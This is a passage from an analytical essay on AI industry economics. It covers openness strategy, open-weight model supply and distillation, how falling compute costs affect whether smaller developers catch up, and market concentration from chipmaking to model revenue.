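where c is a constant. Openness therefore brings in more business at first. But the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations with the newcomer's model, so openness also makes it easier to leave. Experience works the other way. The more people use the application in the first period, the better the deployer understands the developer's model and the cheaper that model is to adapt again. In the second period, the costs are:

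- with the newcomer's model, cQ²/((1 + η)(1 + h))
- with the original model, cQ²/((1 + kQ₁)(1 + h))

Here h is the maximum openness, which both developers choose in the last period because they have no future customers to lose. Q₁ is the application's quality in the first period, which in this model equals how much people use it, and k measures how much the experience helps. The developer has to match the newcomer's price in the second period, so the deployer stays if kQ₁ is at least η.

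The developer has three sensible strategies. The table shows the result of each in one of the paper's examples, where the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the developer can charge the deployer 2.50 or 0.50 per unit, c is 1 and maximum openness is 1.5.

| Value of experience (k) | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's choice in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.50 | 1.50 | Newcomer |
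| 0.20 | Defend | 2.50 | 0.33 | Original developer |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.50 | 1.29 | Original developer |

When experience matters little, keeping the deployer would cost the developer too much, so the developer makes its model fully open and earns what it can right away. Once experience is valuable enough to make keeping the deployer worthwhile, the developer suddenly restricts openness. When experience matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and opens the model up again, because heavy early use ties the deployer to that model.

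A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire. In the last row, the developer could no longer keep the deployer, so the developer would return to charging the high fee. First-period quality would fall from 5.1 to 3.1, while second-period quality would rise from 12.9 to 14.1. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society is larger than the later gain. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with other models. Subsidies for using AI can also backfire, because the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy. A merger of developer and deployer removes the fee between them and helps society when experience matters enough. Otherwise it can do harm, because it rules out the newcomer's model.

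The theory is useful mainly because it shows that a company can have good reasons to release its models openly one year and keep them closed the next. It doesn't predict whether free models will stay near the frontier. Xu and colleagues assume that both AI models are equally capable and that the newcomer's model already exists, so they leave out the cost of training, which is central to premise 2.

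### Whether the dependence remains

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the best-known case that open models don't reduce the power of large companies. In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system. But making and running AI also takes data, labour to prepare it, software for building models and an enormous amount of computing power. A few companies control most of these, so someone who downloads a model still depends on them for nearly everything else.

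They also argue that openness can strengthen the company that provides it. Outsiders learn to use its software, find mistakes in it and build improvements that the company can put into its own products. The word "open" also helps the company lobby against regulation. Sernau had made the same point about free improvements admiringly, calling Meta the one clear winner from the LLaMA leak because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

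Some leading open models come from large companies such as Alibaba and Amazon, which both rent out computers. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a site where people share models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. Outsiders can adapt the model freely, but many of them rely on one company to train it.

A company that uses an open model still needs chips, but depending on several interchangeable suppliers is arguably much better than depending on one. It can get chips from Amazon, CoreWeave or an independent host, and use their competing offers to negotiate. A company that rents a closed model must accept its maker's price, rules and decision about when to retire it. AISI's tests suggest that an open model can save a substantial amount. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6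 cost $15.17.

Companies can also lose control over free software. Hazy Research recalled that Google's TensorFlow once looked unbeatable but lost ground to PyTorch, partly because PyTorch was more open and its developers listened to researchers. Widder and colleagues could answer that PyTorch came from Meta, so the power moved from one large company to another.

The objection is strongest for training models and owning chips, which open weights barely change. It is weaker for running and using models, where a free copy creates competition. It also has little bearing on profits, because if a dozen hosts offer a model nearly as good as the leader's, the leader may have to charge less, even if they all rent their chips from Microsoft.

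### Whether the supply will last

Published models stay available, but they fall steadily further behind if companies stop publishing new ones. Some suppliers have already become less open. Meta published its Llama models through 2025 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and a paid interface. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through such an interface, although Alibaba still publishes other models.

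New suppliers have partly replaced them. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, while keeping its best models closed, and the American startup Thinking Machines published its first model in July 2026. Amazon followed with Ergo in December. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert considers the future of open models more a question of economics than of ability. That seems right, since several companies have built such models but few have shown that they can make money from them.

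The supply of open-weight models may also depend on closed models, because open developers can train on closed models' answers. This method, called distillation, often takes less compute than reinforcement learning, because a good answer shows the model every step, whereas in reinforcement learning it may have to attempt a hard problem many times before it succeeds once. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, closed companies could widen the gap between closed and open models by blocking accounts they suspect of it or by hiding their models' reasoning.

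In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 38 days later, on 17 July. That is very little time to pretrain a network of 2.8 trillion parameters, so any distillation of Fable 5 probably affected only the later stages of training. But those stages matter a lot to the final result, and Moonshot could have distilled earlier models before Fable 5 was released.

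Distillation probably doesn't fully explain open models' progress. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A model that only imitated those two would be unlikely to beat both. However, GLM-5.3 trailed them on a harder test of turning flaws into working attacks.

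Governments could restrict the supply of open-weight models because of claims that distillation is theft or because of safety concerns. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency sees Chinese distillation as a form of theft, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates fear this view could lead to restrictions even on models that developers built independently. On safety, AISI warns that once a developer publishes a model, others can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai had first given the model only to selected security partners and delayed publishing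 its parameters to do safety work.

On 24 July, two days after Kratsios's accusation, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), their economic argument was that open models strengthen competition in chips, clouds and applications as well as among model developers, and reduce the risk of depending on a single provider. The companies conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need capable models too. They described distillation as a common technique and called for targeted rules against its unlawful use.

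Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 2 August the list had grown to 235 and included Amazon and OpenAI (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all profit when other people run models, so their support is some evidence that they don't see open weights as a threat to the businesses that Widder and colleagues worry about. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

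## Whether falling costs close the gap

The cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so outsiders might eventually match today's leading models by training their own, even if nobody published another open-weight model. This is the other main reason to doubt premise 5. But the leaders benefit from the same savings and can use them to build something better. So it matters how fast each cost falls, who gets the savings, and how much customers care about the remaining difference.

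### Four rates of progress

People often quote a single figure for how fast AI gets cheaper, but at least four things are changing at different speeds.

| What is changing | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Peak computing speed per dollar spent on chips | Grows 1.5-fold a year |
| Compute needed to train a model to a fixed level | Falls threefold a year |
| Price of using a model at a fixed level | Falls 5- to 10-fold a year |
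| Best performance on one gaming graphics card | 6–12 months behind the frontier |

Epoch AI estimates that computing speed per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then speed per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Outsiders don't get all of this gain. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much peak speed per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much as an H100. But Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and anyone who rents one also pays Google's profit margin.

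The second rate measures improvements in methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and a group at MIT estimated about threefold. The MIT figure is weak confirmation of the other two because the group derived it from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it reflects the cost of running models more than the cost of training them.

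Prices for users have fallen faster still. In *The Price of Progress*, the same group (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running benchmarks on models from different dates and found that the price of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. They also warn that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Epoch AI found that the drop varied a good deal between tasks. Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits, which doesn't make it any cheaper for an outsider to run the model.

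Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Mozilla's 2026 comparison also suggests a substantial gap for models that fit on a single GPU. Card owners also still depend on someone else to train the models.

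### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of making training more efficient. The access effect is that more people can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets more performance for the same money.

They illustrate this with three developers who have large, medium and small budgets. As efficiency improves, the largest spender is the first to reach a new capability, such as finding security flaws in software. Further improvements later let the medium-budget developer reach it too, but by then the same improvements have given the largest spender something better. The smallest developer does not yet have the original capability.

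The access effect helps a hospital that wants to summarise letters, even if the largest spender now has a better model. But it does little for a startup that hopes to sell the best programming agent, because customers will compare its model with the leaders' newest ones.

The leading companies have put all their savings from better chips into larger training runs and have increased their budgets as well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

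### How long a smaller budget has to wait

The access effect implies a delay that one can calculate. Suppose a developer spends R times as much as an outsider to reach some capability, and the cost of that capability then falls by a factor of g each year. The outsider can afford it after

ln R ÷ ln g years

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a budget 1,000 times smaller and a cost that falls threefold a year, the wait is 6.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 6.3 years. The table adds two other rates. One is for an outsider who benefits only from better chips, and the other combines those chips with methods that improve 2.8-fold a year.

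| Outsider's budget | Only chips improve (1.49-fold) | Cost falls threefold | Chips and methods improve (4.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| One hundredth | 11.5 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| One thousandth | 17.3 years | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |

The delay grows slowly as the gap in budgets widens. An outsider with a hundredth of a large company's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth.

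The calculation assumes that costs keep falling at a steady rate, that the outsider's budget stays the same, and that the outsider learns about better methods as soon as the leaders do and pays the same price for chips. It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, and that the outsider can get the data. Most of these assumptions favour the outsider.

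Copying can greatly shorten the wait. If costs fall threefold a year, a follower who cuts the cost tenfold by skipping the leaders' failed experiments waits 2.1 fewer years. Training on a leading model's answers can save more. For someone who downloads a finished model, the wait doesn't depend on budget and lasts only until somebody publishes a comparable model, which has lately taken months.

Secrecy would lengthen the wait from five years to 17 for an outsider who learned none of the leaders' new methods, invented none, and so had only better chips to rely on.

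All these waits are the time it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If the cost of frontier training kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $1.3 trillion by the time an outsider with a thousandth of the budget caught up with today's model. It is hard to see who would pay for that, so the leaders' spending will probably slow down eventually. Until it does, outsiders will only reach levels that the leaders passed long before.

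### The argument that budgets will stop mattering

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper from MIT, argues that large and small budgets will eventually produce almost equally good models, even if the largest budgets keep growing exponentially. Neil Thompson also led the earlier work on how much computation deep learning needs. On this argument, that need helps developers with less money, because if each further improvement costs many times more than the one before, extra money buys less and less.

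They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with one who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much every year. Both get chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The loss L, the measure of prediction error in the scaling law, then depends on effective compute C:

L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

Effective compute counts a method that is twice as efficient as twice the number of operations. The first $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations. These figures follow from the formula:

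| Year | Larger budget | Loss above 1.7 with $1,000 | Loss above 1.7 with the larger budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The difference between the two models peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the larger budget ends up 200 million times the smaller one. Both models approach a loss of 1.7, which neither can get below. The richer developer gets close sooner, and after that, spending more barely improves its model. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that in the long run it may be impossible to keep a large advantage just by having more capital.

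Measured in years, the outsider falls further behind even as the difference in loss shrinks. In year 10, the $1,000 model has the loss that the larger model had in year 5.2, and in year 15 it has the loss that the larger model had in year 7.8. The outsider takes about twice as long to reach the same loss, so its lag grows from 4.8 years to 7.2.

People who only want to use models catch up much faster in this theory. If running costs fall tenfold, someone with a fixed budget per token can run a model ten times as large, which takes about 100 times the compute to train. With running costs falling ninefold a year, that user can soon afford the best model, provided it is available to them at a price close to its running cost.

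The paper's evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came closer to matching the best models at any price. But large companies trained many cheap models, so this supports the claim about using AI more than the claim about training it. For training, the paper had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute, and the gap between 7-billion-parameter models and the best models seemed to be constant or growing.

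They also raise objections to their own argument, which equates intelligence with predicting human text, an ability that has a limit. A model trained by reinforcement learning or on model-generated data may keep acquiring skills that no human text contains. A tiny difference in average loss can also accompany a large difference in ability, since the few tokens that depend on arithmetic barely affect the average. OpenAI's recent progress in mathematics, which came with apparently small drops in loss, strengthens these objections.

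### Some gaps close and others grow

A year later, the three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). The paper shows that whether small budgets catch up depends on how one measures capability.

They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers' scores eventually disappears even though their compute keeps growing at different exponential rates. Every measure with a maximum is meek. On an exam scored out of 100, for example, a large model can lead by at most two points once the small one gets 98. They call all other measures "mighty". A score with no maximum is nearly always mighty, because it is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

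Their example is two software engineers who use programming agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours, wants as few mistakes as possible in each batch, and will eventually see hardly any difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish without help, and will always prefer the model with more compute behind it.

Both engineers could be using the same two models. If a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, and a single error ruins the job, the longest job it finishes with probability q has about

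−ln q ÷ ε steps

A model with a 1% error rate per step has even odds of completing a job of about 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate has even odds at 693 steps. If the error rate is proportional to the loss above 1.7 in the table, the model with the larger budget can do jobs 2.7 times as long as the $1,000 model's in year 5, 7 times as long in year 10, and 19 times as long in year 15. This ratio grows even though the difference in loss shrinks over most of that period. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so these ratios are only illustrations, but they explain how the two sides of this debate can disagree about the same models.

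In chess, a small budget is enough for most purposes. A larger computer still plays better than a smaller one, but a cheap phone can beat any human. But if companies compete for a contract that goes to the highest-scoring model, the company with the best model wins, however small its lead. A trading firm might pay a lot for a slight advantage over its competitors, while a school that wants help with marking would not.

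Fogelson and colleagues conclude that outspending rivals brings only a temporary lead where customers value a capability with a natural limit, but that "investment is a moat" where they value one without a limit. They expect some parts of the economy to be concentrated and others not. That seems a better forecast than general convergence, though it leaves open how much revenue comes from each kind of work. The length of task a model can complete is an important measure, and long programming jobs are among the things customers now pay most for.

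The theory also concerns the very long run. Even when performance is measured on a scale with a maximum, the gap usually widens before it narrows, and a small company can go bankrupt in the meantime. Under the theory, secret methods would slow outsiders down, but convergence would still happen eventually as long as some progress is shared.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

These calculations apply the same proportional gain from each new method to the $1,000 run and the $340 million run, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

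They started with small versions of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and removed later improvements to see how much more compute each model then needed. Most of the improvements had saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements raised efficiency less than tenfold at small scale, and their estimates for inventions they couldn't test added less than another factor of ten. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

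This seems to be because the most important inventions improve efficiency more in larger runs. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the main earlier design for language models, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended that trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly what they estimate a notable 2023 model used. By this projection, switching from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining inventions about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. In a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only 20.

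This would mean that large developers gained far more from the past decade's research than small ones. But a run of 10¹⁶ operations costs ten cents at the prices in the meek models paper, and is much smaller than anything a real competitor would attempt. A $1,000 run has 10,000 times as many operations, and a straight line between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale gives a gain of nearly 600-fold. Over 11 years that is about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold for notable models. The very largest runs used far more compute, so they may have gained more. With the improvement in chips included, an outsider with a thousandth of the budget would wait about seven years instead of six. For a serious small developer, then, the effect looks like a handicap, but not a decisive one.

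The evidence has other limits. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs well than on scaling transformers, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. An earlier analysis of historical models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), allowed for methods that change how steeply error falls with scale and found that such methods had made very little difference. The experiments are more direct because they hold other things constant, but they stop at methods from 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning.

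Scale could matter more for finding new methods than for using them. If a new method barely helps small models, a laboratory that can only afford small models may drop it. Gundlach and colleagues even consider it possible that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A university limited to small models could not discover such a method on its own, but it could read about the method if the company that found it published the result.

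*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause. Companies may have developed methods that favour large scale because they were already building larger models. On that view, the same effort put into small models might have produced methods that helped small developers more. That would lend some support to the suspicion that the industry's interests shaped the technology, but nobody can observe how the technology would have developed otherwise.

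### Dearer chips and memory in 2026

Renting chips can also become more expensive. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and chips for rent without a contract had sold out. The H100 is a 2022 design, and ageing chips normally lose value. Digital Citizen reports that the price of the newer B200 rose from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80.

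The rise in rental prices probably didn't stop a given level of capability from getting cheaper. If methods kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the compute needed for a given result fell by about 35% over those five months, and the rental bill for a training run to that level would still have fallen by about 10%. But a company with its own chips or an older contract would have saved the full 35%, while an outsider paying the new prices lost most of that saving.

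Posted rental prices rose for newer chips and fell for older ones. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks 75 providers and finds that the median price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the increase for the newest group reflects better hardware, because the group now includes faster chips than it did two years ago.

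The market then turned in November, when rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a report by The Information relayed by the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. The head of Featherless AI, which hosts open models, said he had signed leases of three to five years at 20% below October's average. Prices without a contract fell less, with the B200 down 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

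财联社 gives two reasons for the falling prices. New US export controls left chips in the American market that would otherwise have gone abroad, and expensive loans and delays in building data centres reduced demand from AI companies. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some startups are quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. A few weeks of falling prices don't establish a trend, and Elon Musk says the price of large clusters for training is still rising. If he is right, lower prices have so far helped companies that run or fine-tune models, but not those hoping to train a large one.

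Memory has not become cheaper in the same way. A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than double its price a year earlier (Rojas, 2026). The three companies that make almost all advanced memory now serve AI data centres first. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint, a research firm, as finding that third-quarter revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers of all kinds, was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

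This hurts people who want to run models on their own machines, because a large model needs a lot of memory even for one user. A data centre also pays more for memory, but it can spread the cost over hundreds of users. Graphics cards contain memory too, and Hively (2026) reports in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that their prices have soared, so the $2,500 in Epoch AI's comparison is out of date. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that memory price rises slowed sharply in the last quarter of 2026, but that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Running a model at home may well stay expensive through much of 2027, even if renting a chip gets cheaper.

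## What market shares show, from chips to models

Three companies make nearly all of the memory that has become so expensive, and one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Far more companies make models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each step from raw minerals to finished models using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage market shares. The index is low for models and cloud services and very high for most steps in chipmaking. But the figure for models is among the least reliable in the study, and data on revenue and spending suggest much higher concentration.

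### Six markets on one scale

| Layer | Data behind the figure | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Tokens on the routing service OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 |
| Cloud services | Revenue in 2025, Synergy Research Group | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Market shares in 2025, TrendForce | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market shares in 2025, Counterpoint | 57% | 4,174 |
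| Advanced packaging | TSMC's share in 2025, TrendForce | 90% | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML is the only supplier | 100% | about 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Leading-edge lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the top two rows fall below 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

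Akimitsu adds up the squared shares of the companies that a source names but leaves out the small companies that it lumps together, so each figure is a minimum. The omission hardly matters for packaging, because TSMC's 90% share gives 8,100 and a single competitor with the other 10% would raise that only to 8,200. The memory figure covers the whole market and fits shares of about 57%, 22% and 21% for the three suppliers.

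Akimitsu also grades the evidence and ranks official statistics highest. These include the figures for gallium, a metal used in chips. China produces about 99% of it, which gives an index of 9,804. The memory and packaging figures come from commercial research firms, whose estimates nobody audits. The figures for cloud services and model use are indirect measures. AI chips have no index, only an estimate that one company supplies 86% of them. That share alone would give an index of at least 7,396, but the estimate probably refers to sales rather than computing power, because Google's own chips provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

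The rise from 1,149 to 10,000 also depends on how broadly one defines each market. Akimitsu's lithography market contains only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, while the market for models includes everything from a nearly free model that sorts emails to one that can work on a program for a day. Akimitsu defends the narrow definitions by arguing that a chip maker has no substitute for such a machine. That is a good reason, but some customers of the best programming agents would also say that a cheap model can't replace those agents. An index for those agents alone would probably be much higher than 1,149.

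### Power over the cloud companies

Companies like ASML and TSMC, which don't sell AI as a service, dominate the most concentrated steps. Google and Microsoft depend on them as much as a startup does, though a large customer can reserve more of a scarce supply. High concentration in chip making therefore makes computing power scarcer and perhaps more expensive for everyone, but it doesn't by itself give the cloud companies an advantage.

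Some of these suppliers could do more harm by withholding a product than by raising its price. If an input accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise makes the chip only 0.9% more expensive, but without the input nobody can make the chip. Akimitsu gives gallium as the clearest case. China began requiring licenses to export it in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

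The cloud figure of 1,410 uses worldwide revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity. The two can differ a lot, since Meta owns many chips but has no cloud business. Measured by ownership of AI chips, the index is at least about 1,150 if Google has a quarter of the world's capacity and the other four hyperscalers share 46% equally. The cloud index also varies by region. For the UK and the European Economic Area, the lowest shares in the British regulator's ranges for Amazon, Microsoft and Google give 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, just above the American threshold. A bank that has to keep its records in Europe may care more about that figure than about the worldwide one.

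### Why 1,149 is probably too low for models

OpenRouter gives programmers access to hundreds of models from different companies through one connection. They can switch models by changing little more than a name in their code. On 20 July 2026, the most popular company had 19% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and every other company had less than 16%. The market was about as concentrated as one split equally among nine companies.

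OpenRouter's users are not typical customers. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, so OpenRouter attracts those who want to compare models or find the lowest price. Its figures also leave out requests to developers' own services and cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

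OpenRouter is also fairly small. In late 2025 it handled just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's service for developers had averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October, according to *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter's traffic by the venture capital firm a16z. OpenRouter has since grown to about 30 trillion a day. But Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion a day just for customers who have customised their models. Lambert calls all the available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

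Even on OpenRouter, the July figure is out of date. Yicai Global reports that two DeepSeek models processed 80.4 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. That is a 38% share, and the square of that share alone is about 1,470. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed the same two models processing 91 trillion tokens a week, more than the next eight models combined.

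DeepSeek's share also means something different from Anthropic's. Other companies can host DeepSeek's models and keep the revenue, but only Anthropic and the cloud companies it has agreements with can sell Claude. An index that credits DeepSeek with every token its models produce measures whose models people use, and it may greatly overstate DeepSeek's own business.

### Revenue in 2026

Revenue gives a very different picture from tokens. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to its stock market filing, which Nolan covers. OpenAI's revenue grew about 2.6-fold over a year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*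 (2026).

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion | 27% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 63% |
| July–September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's picked up, though that improvement may not have lasted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales pace at the end of November was the same as two months earlier and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

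If Anthropic and OpenAI were the whole market, the HHI would be 63² + 37², or about 5,340. They aren't, and it is hard to separate what Google earns from its Gemini models from its other sales. But one can work out how much the missing companies would have to earn to change the conclusion. Suppose they have R billion dollars of quarterly revenue between them, spread over many small companies. The index is then

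10,000 × (17² + 10²) / (27 + R)²

| Revenue of all other developers in the quarter | HHI |
|---|---|
| None | 5,336 |
| $5 billion | 3,799 |
| $10 billion | 2,841 |
| $20 billion | 1,761 |

The others would need combined revenue of about $19.5 billion, almost twice OpenAI's, to bring the index down to 1,800. If one company, such as Google, earned much of that, they would need even more. The market for models is therefore probably highly concentrated by revenue, although nobody has the data to say exactly how concentrated.

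The two companies also count revenue differently. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic includes its cloud partners' sales, whereas OpenAI counts only its own portion of the income from some partners. This difference affects the ranking more than the index. If comparable accounting added $3 billion to OpenAI's figure, the index for the two companies would fall only from 5,336 to 5,089.

### What businesses spend

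Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a service like OpenRouter that its customers' programs use to send requests to different models. It publishes shares of both tokens and spending, so the two measures can be compared for the same customers. In June 2026, Anthropic had 32% of the tokens but 61% of the spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). Google and DeepSeek each had 22–25% of the tokens. These shares give an HHI of at least 2,050 for tokens and at least 3,720 for spending.

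The difference comes from price. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that in July Anthropic's customers paid 4.4 times as much per token as other developers' customers. Open-weight models, which are cheaper per token, processed 56% of all tokens on Vercel's service in August but accounted for only 14% of the spending, as Kitson (2026) relays in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

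Vercel's customers are mostly programmers, who seem to especially like Anthropic's models. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies from around the start of 2026, found instead that about 56% of their spending on models went to OpenAI. Anthropic has grown a lot since then, so the survey is probably out of date about who leads. But in both the survey and Vercel's data, a single company got more than half the money.

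| What someone counted | Date | Leader | HHI, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Yicai Global) | November 2026 | DeepSeek, 38% | 1,470 |
| Tokens on Vercel's service | June 2026 | Anthropic, 32% | 2,050 |
| Large companies' spending (a16z) | Around the start of 2026 | OpenAI, 56% | 3,140 |
| Spending on Vercel's service | April 2026 | Anthropic, 61% | 4,310 |

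(The last row comes from Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which also puts Google at 21% and OpenAI at 12%.)

Every measure of spending in the table is far above 1,800, and the only figures below it are for tokens on OpenRouter. Akimitsu's conclusion that the model layer is competitive among companies therefore depends heavily on using OpenRouter's data and measuring share in tokens.

### Why the measures can't simply be combined

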